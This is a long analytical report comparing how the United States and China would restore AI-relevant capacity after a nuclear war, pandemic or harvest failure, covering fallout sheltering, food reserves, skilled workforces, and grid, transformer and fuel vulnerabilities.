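Dose rate after t hours = rate at 1 hour × t^(−1.2)

Total dose from hour 1 to hour t = 5 × rate at 1 hour × (1 − t^(−0.2))

If the radiation level at a location is 300 rem per hour one hour after detonation (the rem is a unit of radiation dose), a person in the open there would receive about 810 rem over the next 48 hours, 60% of it in the first six. The table uses typical protection factors and the health effects that Kristensen and colleagues list for each dose.

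| Place | Protection factor | Dose over 48 hours | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoors | 1 | 810 rem | Death in almost all cases |
| Wooden house | 3 | 270 rem | Radiation sickness; perhaps one in ten dies |
| Basement of a house | 10 | 81 rem | Mild nausea at most |
| Public shelter of the Cold War standard | 40 | 20 rem | None or slight |

The first increases in protection from fallout save the most lives. Fallout that would almost certainly kill someone on the street would make someone in a basement only mildly ill. A proper shelter adds little benefit over a basement unless the fallout is much heavier.

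By the same calculation, a crew that went outside at this site after 49 hours would receive about 20 rem in its first eight-hour shift, compared with about 2 rem for a crew that waited two weeks. In most places, fallout alone would therefore delay repairs to a power station or data center by days or weeks. The calculation does not hold near a damaged nuclear reactor, whose radioactive material decays far more slowly.

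### China's civil air defense

China still builds shelters. Its Civil Air Defense Law (全国人大常委会, *中华人民共和国人民防空法*, 1996) requires new civilian buildings in cities to include basements that people can use as shelters in wartime. The state and society share the costs. Private investors may also build shelters, which they run in peacetime and keep the income from.

As a result, most of the shelters have everyday uses, many as parking garages, shops or storerooms. Chongqing has restaurants in its old tunnels, and several cities open shelters to residents during heat waves. Daily use keeps a basement lit and drained, but in an emergency someone has to clear out the cars and goods, and a blast door that has stood open for 20 years may not close. The rule applies to new urban buildings, so coverage should be best in recently built districts and poor in old neighborhoods and villages. There is little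 public evidence on how many of the basements could still withstand a blast. Nearly all of them should protect against fallout, because the mass of the concrete tower overhead blocks radiation whether or not the doors work.

Chinese cities also hold civil defense drills. On September 20, 2025, Shanghai sounded its air-raid sirens everywhere except around its two airports, for the 18th year. 生命与灾害's *国防连你我，平安系万家* (2025), an article in a Shanghai magazine on disaster safety, describes evacuation drills that day in residential areas, high-rises and crowded public places. It is unclear how well these drills would prepare a city of 25 million for a real attack. *锻造打仗型国防动员体系* (李, 2026), an article in a Chinese military newspaper, calls for stronger city air defenses, for training in neighborhoods, schools and firms, and for concealing and hardening important companies, transport hubs and communications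 sites. 李 presumably thinks the present arrangements fall short.

China's revised National Defense Mobilization Law, which took effect on October 1, 2026, has a chapter on preventing and relieving "war disasters" (人民日报 [People's Daily], *《中华人民共和国国防动员法》自2026年10月1日起施行*, 2026). The state must grade important military, economic and social targets by the protection they need, and the organizations responsible for each target must plan and rehearse emergency repairs. Local governments decide on evacuations within their own areas, and the next level of government decides on evacuations across their boundaries. After an attack, local governments must rescue the injured, house the displaced and restore normal production and life as soon as possible.

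China's 2010 National Defense Mobilization Law already had a chapter with the same title, according to JETRO's Japanese translation, *中華人民共和国国防動員法* (2026). China has therefore assigned these duties by law for 16 years, but that doesn't show that local officials could carry them out. The requirement for repair plans is the most useful part for restoring data centers and fabs, provided the government counts such sites as important targets.

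China's Ministry of Emergency Management handles ordinary disasters. China Daily's *Nation to strengthen emergency response, prevention* (2026) reports that the ministry's plans through 2030 include a better spread of supply warehouses, so that relief reaches disaster victims within eight hours. This would be valuable after an earthquake, but in a nuclear war many of the warehouses would be in or near the targets.

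### The American side

In 1961 the United States federal government began a public shelter program. It surveyed existing buildings, marked shelters with yellow-and-black signs, and stocked many basements with water and crackers. It stopped maintaining the shelters in the 1970s, and no national network replaced them.

The remaining civil defense measure is federal advice, which for a nuclear detonation is to get inside the nearest solid building, go to the basement or the middle, stay there for at least 24 hours, and listen for instructions. As the dose table shows, this is good advice for fallout, and it costs almost nothing. People need to know it beforehand because phones and broadcasts may fail. It also works less well where few houses have basements, such as in Florida and much of Texas and California.

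The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) would coordinate federal help, but staff losses have weakened it. *FEMA Workforce* (2026), an August report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that more than 4,300 employees left in fiscal year 2025, 55% more than the year before. FEMA's workforce fell from an average of 25,134 that year to 20,968 by April 2026. Officials told GAO that FEMA had lost experienced people and much of its institutional knowledge.

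FEMA cut staff before anyone had worked out how many it needed. The agency withdrew its strategic plan in 2025 and had not replaced it. As of July 2026, it had gone 18 months without a Senate-confirmed head, under four successive acting leaders. The Trump administration at first planned to abolish FEMA and leave disasters to the states. It dropped that plan, and in May 2026 the president nominated Cameron Hamilton to run the agency.

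The recent cuts worsened an existing staff shortage at FEMA. In the autumn of 2024, before the cuts, hurricanes Helene and Milton hit the Southeast within two weeks of each other, and FEMA deployed 13,500 employees, the most in its history. By November only 4% of its field staff were available for another disaster. An attack on 20 cities would overwhelm the agency at any staffing level it has ever had. In 2025 it averaged about one employee for every 13,500 Americans. States, cities, utilities and the armed forces would do most of the rescue and repair work, so FEMA's decline probably matters more in the pandemic and harvest cases, where a national coordinator could still reach most of the country.

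### How many lives shelters would save

The best evidence for shelters comes from the simulated attack on Luoning. Kristensen and colleagues calculated an average of 18 million casualties if everyone stayed outdoors for the first 48 hours and 4.7 million if everyone stayed indoors, a reduction of nearly three-quarters. Tripling the number of American warheads from 20 to 60 raised casualties by a factor of 2.3, so staying indoors could more than offset a threefold increase in the size of an attack of this kind.

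The effect on deaths is larger but less certain. Kristensen and colleagues say that two-thirds of the casualties outdoors would die, compared with a fifth of those indoors, which gives 12 million deaths in the outdoor case and about 0.9 million in the indoor case. They describe their central estimate of 3.5 million as an average of the two cases, but the actual average is 6.5 million, so the death tolls are only a rough guide.

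The 18 million figure is based on everyone staying in the open for two days, which few people would do if they knew about the fallout. The 4.7 million figure is based on everyone sheltering in ordinary buildings, so China's purpose-built basements would lower that figure, not the 18 million. Shelter did far less to reduce casualties in the attack on American cities, where the estimate of 41 million is already based on everyone being indoors.

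Critics of civil defense object that people would not have time to reach a shelter, which is a strong objection to blast shelters but a much weaker one to fallout shelters. A missile from an American submarine in the Pacific would take about 30 minutes to reach central China, and the warning would have to pass from radar operators to officials to the public within that time. A resident of a Shanghai tower might get to the basement if the sirens sounded promptly, but most people at work or on the road would not reach a shelter that could save them from the blast. Fallout takes at least several minutes to arrive near the explosion and many hours to travel a few hundred kilometers. If a crisis built up over days, evacuation could save more people than either kind of shelter, though the enemy might take it as a sign that an attack was coming.

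The other objection is that the final death toll would depend on famine. If smoke ruined the harvest, many of the people saved by shelters might starve within a year or two. After a large exchange, famine could outweigh everything civil defense achieved. After a small one that left farms and railways mostly working, the people saved would stay alive, including the electricians and engineers either country would need first. China's better shelters are therefore most useful in a smaller war, even though it would have more people to protect in a large one.

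## Food, population and skilled workers

Whether survivors of a nuclear war starved would depend largely on how high the smoke from burning cities rose. Rain washes smoke out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but no rain falls in the stratosphere, which begins roughly 10 to 15 kilometers up, so smoke that gets there can stay for years. Sunlight heats the dark soot, which lifts it higher, and winds spread it around the globe. Less light reaches the fields, the air cools and the summer monsoons weaken. Crops grow more slowly in the cold, and some never ripen.

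### Harvests under soot

Scientists have estimated the losses by running three models in sequence. A climate model calculates the weather under a given amount of soot, a crop model uses that weather to estimate yields of corn, rice, soybeans and wheat, and a fishery model estimates the catch at sea. With 5 million tonnes of soot, farmland cools by up to 1.5°C and the world's crop calories fall by 7% over the first five years, which would be the largest drop since UN records began in 1961. With 150 million tonnes, farmland cools by up to 14.8°C (the world as a whole was about 5°C colder than today in the last ice age), and crop production is down by about 90% in the third and fourth years.

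The table shows the change in each country's food calories in the second year after the war, compared with 2010. The modelers assumed that international food trade had stopped and that people had eaten all stored food in the first year. In the "usual" columns, farmers keep feeding animals the same share of the crop. In the "half" columns, people eat half of the grain that would have gone to animals.

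| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons on cities | US, usual | China, usual | US, half | China, half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | −11% | −14% | +71% | −2% |
| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | −46% | −47% | −0.5% | −41% |
| 27 | 250 of 50 kilotons | −62% | −64% | −33% | −60% |
| 37 | 250 of 100 kilotons | −76% | −78% | −60% | −75% |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | −86% | −84% | −79% | −82% |
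| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | −99% | −99.5% | −99% | −99.6% |

The change in weather would affect farming almost equally in the two countries, since most of their farmland lies at similar latitudes. The United States has an advantage because it grows far more grain than its people eat and feeds much of it to animals, so people could eat that grain instead. This reserve would help most after a moderate loss. With 16 million tonnes of soot, Americans who ate half of the animals' grain would have about as much food as in 2010, while the Chinese would lose two-fifths of theirs. With 150 million tonnes, almost nothing would grow in either country.

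The first five of these scenarios are wars between India and Pakistan, and the last includes attacks on the United States, Russia, China and several American allies. None of them is a war between the United States and China.

The estimates also use food data from 2010, and China's corn crop has grown by more than half since then. Most of the increase feeds animals, so China could probably gain more from feeding people the crops now fed to animals than the table shows. Other assumptions are too optimistic for both countries. The crop model leaves out killing frosts and shortages of fuel and fertilizer. It also treats winter wheat, which makes up nearly all of China's wheat, like spring wheat, although winter wheat would be in the ground during the coldest months. However, the model also assumes that farmers would not switch to hardier crops or move planting to warmer regions, which could reduce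 losses.

Soot also damages the ozone layer. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates that a war releasing 5 million tonnes of soot would cause 5,300 to 9,800 extra skin cancer deaths worldwide in the following 10 to 15 years. The famine would kill far more people, but stronger ultraviolet light would also shorten the time farm workers could safely spend outdoors. No one has yet quantified its effect on crops.

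### How much soot would reach the stratosphere

The first step in this chain is the weakest. According to *Upper Atmosphere Smoke Injection from Large Areal Fires* (2020), most climate studies of nuclear war assume a set quantity of smoke at a set height and do not calculate how the smoke got there.

In 2018 Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated a single nuclear explosion over part of Atlanta in fine detail, then put the resulting smoke into a global climate model to represent a 100-weapon war between India and Pakistan. In the simulation, most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove, and there was little cooling.

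Robock, Toon and Bardeen, who had worked on the nuclear winter models, replied in 2019 that the simulated district surrounded a country club and held much less fuel than a dense South Asian city. They also thought the simulation was too short, since a city can burn for hours. The Los Alamos group stood by its estimate. In later simulations at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, the result depended heavily on the amount of fuel per square meter. This gives some support to the objection but does not restore the original numbers.

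Large forest fires in Canada in 2017 and in Australia in 2019 and 2020 showed that sunlight can lift smoke higher into the atmosphere. The fires put up to a million tonnes of smoke into the stratosphere, where it rose further and lasted for months. But only about 2% of that smoke was soot, and forest fires are a poor guide to how a bombed city would burn.

The soot totals in the table are therefore best treated as assumed conditions, since they can't be firmly tied to a number of warheads. A US–China war that targeted silos, ships and bases might produce very little soot, while one that burned dozens of cities could plausibly produce the amounts in the middle rows. The dispute over soot does not apply to volcanic winters. After Tambora erupted in Indonesia in 1815, crops failed as far away as New England, and farmers there sold animals they could no longer feed.

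### Food in store

In *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture*, Richards (2025) calculated how long the United States could feed its people if every crop died at once. With rations of 2,100 kilocalories a day, little waste, and all edible crops going to people, food stocks would last 21 to 22 months if the crops died in September, just before the main harvest, and almost 70 months if they died in December, just after it.

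The American figure of 21 to 22 months of food is not evidence of a lead over China, because Richards could estimate how stocks vary through the year only for the United States. On international data that count each crop just before its own harvest, China had 20 months of food and the United States 18. These data are from 2021 and can be badly wrong for some countries, but a second source gave similar results for these two, with a little over 19 months for China and 16 for the United States.

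More recent figures suggest that both countries now have somewhat less food. In June, the US Department of Agriculture (USDA (2026)) expected China to end the 2025/26 season with 178 million tonnes of corn, 105 million of rice and 44 million of soybeans. On the same ration, with 13% waste, these stocks would feed China for about 12 months. China's wheat reserve, the world's largest, would add four more months if it is about 120 million tonnes, as in recent years. The same four crops would feed the United States for about 13 months. These totals leave out meat, sugar, vegetable oil and other foods, which explains part of the gap with Richards's estimates. China's corn stocks have also shrunk, from 211 million tonnes two years earlier.

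China therefore has a small lead in food reserves at the low point of the year, but the United States has a large one after the autumn harvest. *USDA Lowers Corn Yield to 179.6 BPA* (DTN Progressive Farmer, 2026) gives the latest forecast for the 2026 American corn crop as 15.893 billion bushels, or about 404 million tonnes, which could feed every American for almost five years. China's corn and rice harvests together add about 16 months to its supply. In December, China might have enough food for two and a half years and the United States enough for six.

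Stocks last much longer if the fields still produce something. The estimates here assume that harvests stay at the level in the "half" columns and that food supplies in 2010 were roughly 3,000 kilocalories per person per day in China and 3,600 in the United States. After 16 million tonnes of soot, Chinese harvests would cover about three-quarters of the ration, and 16 months of stocks could fill the gap for about five years. After 27 million tonnes, harvests would cover half the ration, and the stocks would run out in under three years. In both cases, the United States could still barely meet its ration from its own fields.

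This works only if rationing starts at once, while the shops are still full, and if the government controls the grain. Much of China's reserve is in state warehouses. American corn is spread over some 4,000 commercial storage sites and 300,000 farms, by Richards's count, which makes it hard to destroy and hard to requisition.

Americans' body fat is another reserve. Richards estimates that the average American adult could hypothetically go more than 100 days without food before reaching the low end of a healthy weight. A population eating less than the full ration could make its food stocks last considerably longer, though people doing heavy work could not eat much less for long.

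### What the end of trade would do

China imported 112 million tonnes of soybeans in 2025/26 and grew only 21 million, according to USDA. Its soybean stocks would cover about four months of normal use. Most of the beans become cooking oil and feed for pigs and chickens, so an end to imports would cut off much of China's meat and oil before it affected the supply of rice and wheat. China would have to slaughter a large part of its herds, which would provide extra meat for a while. By contrast, it imports only about 2% of its corn.

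The United States, by contrast, exported 84 million tonnes of corn and 41 million of soybeans in the same season, enough to feed all Americans for more than 19 months. If trade ended, that food would stay in the country. The surplus varies by crop, however. USDA's *World Agricultural Supply and Demand Estimates* (October 2026) puts this year's American wheat crop at 1,534 million bushels, the smallest since 1970.

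In the pandemic case, farmland would be undamaged, but planting, harvesting and delivery would be at risk. American farms need few workers but a lot of diesel, fertilizer and spare parts. Chinese farms are smaller and could switch to hand labor more easily.

### Food from natural gas

If crops failed almost completely, a country would need food that does not come from plants. The most promising source Richards found is a kind of bacterium that lives on methane, the main component of natural gas. Workers feed natural gas, oxygen, ammonia and mineral salts into a tall steel tank, where the bacteria multiply. The workers then separate the cells from the liquid, heat them to make them safe to eat, and dry them into a protein-rich powder. Companies already sell such powder as animal feed.

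Feeding all Americans this way would take about 73 million tonnes of powder a year from more than 700 large plants. Richards estimates that the plants would use 16% of the country's natural gas and 6% of its electricity, and cost about $530 billion to build. The equipment would take about half of a year's stainless steel production. Converted paper mills and ethanol plants could make sugar from wood to supplement the powder, but people would still need extra vitamins and fats.

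The main difficulty is time. A first plant would normally take about 50 months to design, build and start up. Richards thinks an emergency effort might cut that to 29 months, or 22 if the engineers had built one before. A disaster in September would leave 21 to 22 months of food, so even the fastest schedule would have no slack. A disaster in December would leave ample time.

Richards roughly guesses that the United States would have a 45% chance of replacing agriculture before its food stocks ran out, and China a 10% chance. Much of the difference comes from gas and industrial capacity per person. China could make hydrogen from coal and feed it to other bacteria, but the plants would cost the equivalent of 37% of a year's manufacturing and construction output, compared with 16% for the United States.

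The 10% figure seems too low. Measuring industry in dollars understates how much steel and concrete China can produce. Chongqing also already has a commercial plant that makes fish feed from natural gas, so some Chinese engineers have the experience that would save seven months. The United States is still better placed, mainly because it has plenty of gas and far fewer people to feed. This assumes undamaged industry. After a large nuclear war, neither country could build hundreds of fermentation plants in two years.

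### The two populations

A slightly larger share of people are of working age in China than in the United States.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Population, 2025 | 342 million | 1,405 million |
| Aged 15 to 64 | about 221 million (65%) | about 970 million (69%) |
| Aged 65 or over | 18% | 16% |
| Children and elderly per 100 people aged 15 to 64 | about 55 | about 45 |
| Births, 2025 | 3.6 million | 7.9 million |
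| Life expectancy | 79 years | 79 years |
| Farm workers | about 2 million | about 160 million |
| Factory workers | about 12.6 million | over 100 million |

China's population is falling by more than three million a year, but this would hardly affect a ten-year recovery because everyone who would do the work is already alive. The decline would matter if recovery took a generation. China has 4.4 times as many working-age people as the United States but only 2.2 times as many births, so its advantage in young workers would eventually shrink by half. Immigration, which has kept the American workforce growing, would probably stop.

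Allowing for illness and disability, perhaps 55% to 60% of people in either country could do farm or factory work. Chinese people are more likely to have done it before. More than a fifth of Chinese workers farm, compared with less than 2% of American workers, and many Chinese city dwellers grew up in villages. But many of China's farmers are old, and most young people have left farming. China also has tens of millions of healthy people in their fifties who retired early because its pension ages were among the lowest in the world until they began to rise in 2025.

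The two populations differ less in health than in wealth. Life expectancy is about the same, but the World Health Organization estimated that in 2021 the Chinese could expect about 69 years in good health and Americans about 64. About two-fifths of American adults are obese, and half of Chinese men smoke. More than a tenth of adults in both countries have diabetes, and those who need insulin would die within weeks if supplies failed.

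The next table shows what would remain after losses of 10% and 50% if they fell evenly across the population. The figures for chip workers are industry estimates from 2023 and 2024.

| | Before | After losing 10% | After losing 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| US population | 342 million | 308 million | 171 million |
| China's population | 1,405 million | 1,264 million | 702 million |
| US, aged 15 to 64 | 221 million | 199 million | 111 million |
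| China, aged 15 to 64 | 970 million | 873 million | 485 million |
| US chip workers | 345,000 | 310,000 | 172,000 |
| China's chip workers | 790,000 | 711,000 | 395,000 |

If China lost half its working-age people, it would still have more than twice as many as the United States has today, so the number of workers is unlikely to limit its recovery. But a larger population also needs more food, and the United States' smaller population could be an advantage after a moderate harvest failure.

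A real catastrophe would kill some groups more than others. COVID-19 killed mostly the old, while the 1918 influenza killed many young adults. For the same number of deaths, a disease like the 1918 influenza would do far more economic harm. War would kill city dwellers first.

### Engineers and AI researchers

Chinese universities award well over a million engineering degrees a year, and American ones award roughly 200,000. The quality varies, but China also awards more doctorates in science and engineering. The chip industries in both countries report shortages of workers. An American industry forecast from 2023 was that 67,000 jobs would go unfilled by 2030, and a Chinese forecast was that the industry there would be short about 230,000 people in 2024.

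Degrees are a poor measure of readiness to run a fab, because much of the skill comes from years on a particular production line. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC blamed delays at its first advanced fab in Arizona partly on a lack of experienced workers, and brought in hundreds of technicians from Taiwan. Chinese fabs have long relied on foreign engineers to maintain some imported machines.

The United States has had the stronger AI research workforce, but most of it came from abroad. Of the researchers with papers accepted in 2022 at NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, 42% worked in the United States and 28% in China. About 37% of those working in the United States had earned their first degree there, and 38% had earned it in China. Place of first degree only approximates place of birth, but it implies that about three-fifths of leading researchers in the United States grew up elsewhere.

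China relies much less on foreigners than the United States does. More than half of the researchers behind papers from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had studied and worked only in China. About a quarter had spent time at American institutions.

Foreign researchers in the United States might not go home after a pandemic or a failed harvest, especially if travel stopped and food was scarcer in their home countries. Of 100 leading Chinese researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. In a war with China, the US government might bar Chinese researchers from sensitive work or detain them. It made a similar mistake with Qian Xuesen, a founder of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, who lost his security clearance in 1950 on suspicion of communism. The United States let him leave for China in 1955, and he went on to lead the missile program there.

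### Numbers against irreplaceable people

A country can have plenty of engineers and still lack the few who can do a particular job. Suppose a fab depends on five jobs that each take ten years to learn. The table shows the chance that at least one trained person survives in each of the five jobs if deaths are random.

| People who can do each job | If 10% of people die | If 50% of people die |
|---|---|---|
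| One | 59% | 3% |
| Two | 95% | 24% |
| Four | over 99% | 72% |

Having two people trained for each job is nearly enough protection against a 10% loss, but after a 50% loss even four may be too few. China's larger workforce should give it more backups for the jobs its engineers already do. Neither country has backups for jobs that nobody there has ever done. Deaths would also be clustered, so if all four experts work in the same building, one warhead or outbreak could kill them together.

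The need for skilled workers depends on the level of AI recovery. A small team can run an existing model, and both countries have many thousands of people who could learn to do it from published instructions. Training a frontier model takes more experience, but perhaps only a few hundred people. DeepSeek's papers had about 200 authors. Waldinger found that the loss of scientists did more lasting harm than the loss of buildings. This finding is most relevant to frontier training, because a few exceptional researchers might determine whether a country improves on old methods or only repeats them. Chip-making needs thousands of specialists in each large fab and many more at its suppliers.

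Location could offset part of the American lead in training. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, and much of Google's AI staff works less than an hour's drive to the south. China's leading AI companies are spread across Beijing, Hangzhou, Shanghai and Shenzhen. A small attack on cities might therefore kill a larger share of American AI researchers than of Chinese ones. But Google DeepMind is based in London, so some of its researchers would survive an attack that spared Britain, though they might be unable or unwilling to move to the United States.

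Either government could feed its specialists through a famine. American chip workers and their families number perhaps a million people, who would need about 0.3% of the national ration. But the fabs would also need power station crews, truck drivers, chemical workers and mechanics, who would have to be fed along with their families.

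## Electricity and fuel

Most data centers need a working grid. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, though less per person. The American total below follows from forecasts by the EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency. The Chinese total comes from Sxcoal's *China Dec power generation edges up 0.1% YoY, NBS* (2026) and leaves out small generators. Including them would raise it above 10,000 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billions of kilowatt-hours).

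| 2025 | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity generated | about 4,260 TWh | 9,716 TWh |
| Per person | about 12,500 kWh | about 6,900 kWh |
| Generating capacity at year's end | about 1,300 GW | 3,890 GW |
| Share from coal | about 17% | over 50% |
| Share from natural gas | about 40% | about 3% |
| Share from nuclear | about 18% | about 5% |
| Share from hydropower | about 6% | about 14% |
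| Share from wind and solar | about 18% | 22% |

China is also adding capacity much faster than the United States. It added more than 430 gigawatts (GW) of wind and solar in 2025 (Xinhua, *China's newly installed wind, solar power capacity up 22 pct in 2025*, 2026). Its total capacity grew by 16.1% (China Services Info, *China records historic green power shift*), or about 540 GW, which is two-fifths of total US capacity. American developers plan a record 86 GW for 2026, and pv magazine (2026) reports that 93% of it is solar, wind and batteries.

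Capacity overstates China's lead, because solar panels produce nothing at night. In the first quarter of 2026, Chinese generating equipment ran for an average of 703 hours, or about a third of the time, according to GMT8 Press' *The National Energy Administration releases national electricity statistics for January-March 2026* (2026). A better test of spare capacity compares peak demand with the capacity of plants that can run on demand (coal, gas, nuclear and hydro). On that measure, China had about a third more than it needed at its 2025 summer peak, and the United States had 15% to 20% more.

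Neither country should run short of generating capacity at first, because demand would collapse along with industry. Data centers use about 5% of American electricity and perhaps 1% to 2% of China's. Getting fuel to the surviving plants and power to the buildings that need it would matter more than the number of plants.

### Which plants would keep running

After a war, plants with fuel on site would have an advantage. American coal plants typically hold about three months' supply and Chinese ones about a month's. Gas plants store almost no gas, and only some keep a few days of backup oil, so a broken pipeline would soon shut them down. This is a serious weakness for the United States, which gets two-fifths of its electricity from gas. Some pipeline compressors also run on electricity. In the Texas cold spell of February 2021, utilities cut power to gas wells and compressors, which left power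 stations with even less gas.

A nuclear reactor holds fuel for a year or more but normally shuts down when the grid fails. It then needs power from outside, or from its own diesel generators, to cool the fuel. American plants typically store about a week of diesel. In a longer blackout, operators would have to keep finding more to avoid the risk of a nuclear accident.

In the pandemic case, every kind of power plant is short of crews. Wind turbines and solar panels can run for months with little attention, but operators still have to balance the grid. Nuclear operators are licensed for particular reactors, so a utility can't easily borrow replacements. China's coal supply is probably more vulnerable than the American gas supply, because coal depends on daily trains and more than two million mine workers, many of whom work together underground. Existing gas wells can keep producing with far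 fewer people.

The harvest case would hurt China's power supply slightly more than that of the United States. If smoke halved the sunlight and cut river flow by a quarter, China would lose about 9% of its electricity and the United States about 6%. Both could replace this by running their coal and gas plants more, since many of them normally stand idle for much of the year. But the colder weather would also raise demand for heating, and heavy snow could bury solar panels and block coal trains.

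### Restarting a dead grid

Most power stations can't start by themselves. A large coal plant uses 5% to 10% of its own output for pumps, fans and the mills that grind its coal, so it needs electricity before it can make any. Restarting a grid without outside help is called a black start, and it goes roughly as follows:

1. Operators find out what is damaged and open the circuit breakers, dividing the dead grid into sections.
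2. They start a few generators that need no outside power, usually hydroelectric plants or small gas turbines with a diesel engine or battery to get them going.
3. They send power down a chosen line to a larger station and start that. A long line with few customers on it can push the voltage dangerously high, so they energize it in stages.
4. They reconnect customers in small blocks. If demand jumps too far ahead of supply, the generators slow down, and safety equipment disconnects them. A common rule limits each block to 5% of the generating capacity then running. With 100 megawatts (MW) running, that means 5 MW, or a few thousand homes.
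5. They repeat this in several places, which creates separate islands of supply.
6. They join the islands. The two sides must match in voltage, frequency and timing before anyone closes the breaker between them, or the surge can damage generators and collapse both islands.

Spain and Portugal lost their whole grid on April 28, 2025. Spain's grid operator had the transmission network running again in about 16 hours, using hydroelectric plants and power from France and Morocco. But almost no equipment had been damaged, and the neighboring countries' grids were still working.

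A restart becomes harder the longer it takes. The batteries that operate breakers and communications at a substation typically last 8 to 24 hours. After that, crews must bring generators to each site, and they need fuel, roads and working radios to do it. Homes that have been without power for hours also draw two to five times their usual load when it returns, because every heater and refrigerator switches on at once. The black-start generators, which can start without power from the grid, may also fail. During the 2021 cold spell, the Texas grid came within about four and a half minutes of collapse while roughly half of its black-start generators were having problems.

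The United States has three main grids, covering the East, the West and most of Texas, with only weak links between them. A collapse in one would not necessarily spread to the others, but the others could send it very little power. About 3,000 utilities supply the country's electricity. They have long lent each other repair crews after storms, but no single company could order them all to give priority to a data center or a transformer factory.

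Two state companies, State Grid and China Southern Power Grid, run nearly all of China's network. They can move crews and spare parts across many provinces on a single order, and they use more standardized equipment. Their weak point is their dependence on long lines that carry power from the west to the coast. These lines have a capacity of 340 GW, according to China Services Info, equal to more than a fifth of China's peak demand in 2025. Many carry direct current, and the usual type of converter station works only if the grid at the receiving end is already live. Shanghai and Guangdong would therefore have to restart from local plants first. If a warhead destroyed a line's converter station, they would go without that line's power for years.

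### Large power transformers

Large transformers are probably the hardest part of either grid to replace. Power stations use them to raise the voltage for long-distance lines, and cities and big data centers use them to lower it again. Each is custom-built, with copper windings around a core of electrical steel, inside a tank of oil. One can weigh up to 400 tonnes, so moving it may require a special railcar and reinforced bridges.

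In 2025 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average American wait at 128 weeks for a large power transformer and 144 weeks for the kind that connects a power station to the grid. It estimated that imports would supply about 80% of the power transformers the country bought that year, and that supply would still fall 30% short of demand. Manufacturers are expanding, including Hitachi Energy, which expects to open a $457 million factory in Virginia in 2028. But only one American company, Cleveland-Cliffs, makes the electrical steel that transformers need.

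China has roughly 60% of the world's transformer manufacturing capacity and makes its own electrical steel, in far larger quantities than the United States does. Chinese buyers reportedly wait a year or less for a transformer. Several of the main factories are well inland, in cities such as Xi'an and Hengyang, so a small attack on the coast might spare them.

The American problem would be much worse without trade. In 2019, US factories made 137 large power transformers and the country imported 617. If a war destroyed 500 and imports stopped, replacing them at the 2019 rate of domestic production would take more than three and a half years, even if the factories survived and had enough steel and copper. New factories would shorten this, but factories need power, so the first transformers would have to go to the transformer makers' own suppliers.

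The US government has recognized the shortage. Under the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law for directing and funding production, the president has determined that transformers are "essential to the national defense", according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). The first grid project funded under this determination will receive up to $50 million for about 290 MW of transmission capacity in Virginia and West Virginia. The project will help the local utility but add little to the national stock of spare transformers.

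Salvaging transformers would be quicker. A country that has lost half its factories no longer needs every transformer that served them, so crews could move some to where they are more useful, though differences in voltage and connections often limit which ones can be swapped. In a 2012 demonstration, an American research team trucked three specially designed spare transformers from St. Louis to Houston and had them working in less than a week. Ukraine has kept much of its grid running through years of Russian attacks by moving equipment and accepting donated transformers, but donations would be unlikely after a catastrophe that also struck the donors.

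The transformer shortage is less severe for AI than the national figures suggest. A few working transformers could supply a large data center, and a determined government in either country could find them. Restoring the hundreds of suppliers that a chip industry depends on would take many more transformers.

### Electromagnetic pulse and solar storms

A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the atmosphere causes no blast damage on the ground but produces an electromagnetic pulse (EMP). From 400 kilometers above Kansas, the pulse would reach most of the continental United States. The first of its three parts lasts billionths of a second and can damage electronics such as the relays that protect the grid. The second resembles lightning, which grids already guard against. The third lasts for seconds or minutes and drives unwanted currents through long power lines.

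A solar storm produces only the slow kind of current, which is nearly steady and can last for hours or days. Transformers are built for current that reverses 50 or 60 times a second. The steady current pushes a transformer's steel core past the point where it can hold more magnetism. Stray magnetic fields then heat the surrounding metal, and the transformer draws so much extra power that the grid's voltage may collapse. In March 1989, a storm blacked out Quebec in about 90 seconds. Six million people lost power, but most had it back in nine hours. The same storm ruined a transformer at a nuclear plant in New Jersey.

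Experts disagree about whether an extreme solar storm would usually cause a voltage collapse or destroy many transformers. A 2008 workshop report from the US National Academies described an analysis in which such a storm put more than 300 large American transformers at risk, with recovery taking 4 to 10 years. In 2012 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the grid, concluded that a voltage collapse was much more likely than mass transformer failure. Operators could probably restore power within hours or days of a voltage collapse.

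Estimates vary even more for EMP. Members of a commission that Congress set up to study the threat have warned that a year-long blackout could kill up to 90% of Americans, mostly through hunger and social collapse. But the utility-funded Electric Power Research Institute estimated in 2017 that a single high-altitude explosion would put only 3 to 14 large transformers at risk of overheating. The gap is partly because the commission recommended planning for a field of 85 volts per kilometer, while the institute used a maximum of about 35. The institute later found more reason to worry about the fast pulse, which could disable many relays and controls at once.

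The low estimates of transformer damage seem more credible, because they account for how quickly the metal heats up, and the slow pulse ends within minutes. Even if they are right, crews might have to replace electronics at hundreds of substations before they could begin a black start, and the pulse that damaged the electronics could also damage their radios. The 90% figure describes what would follow a year without power and isn't evidence that a blackout would last that long.

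A solar storm would probably hit the United States harder than China. Earth's magnetic pole tilts toward North America, so New York is much closer to it than Beijing is, although the two cities are at almost the same latitude. China's very long power lines partly offset this advantage because they collect more current.

### Oil, gas and coal

The United States produces about 13.6 million barrels of crude oil a day, more than any other country, and China about 4.3 million. China imported a record 11.6 million barrels a day in 2025, according to Oil & Gas Journal. The United States exports natural gas, while China imports about 40% of the gas it uses. If trade stopped, Americans could fuel their trucks, farms and generators from domestic wells for as long as the refineries worked.

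Refineries would be the United States' weak point in a war. More than half of the country's refining capacity is on or near the Gulf Coast, and many plants there work best with heavy imported crude. China's refineries are also concentrated near the coast, in provinces such as Shandong, Zhejiang and Guangdong.

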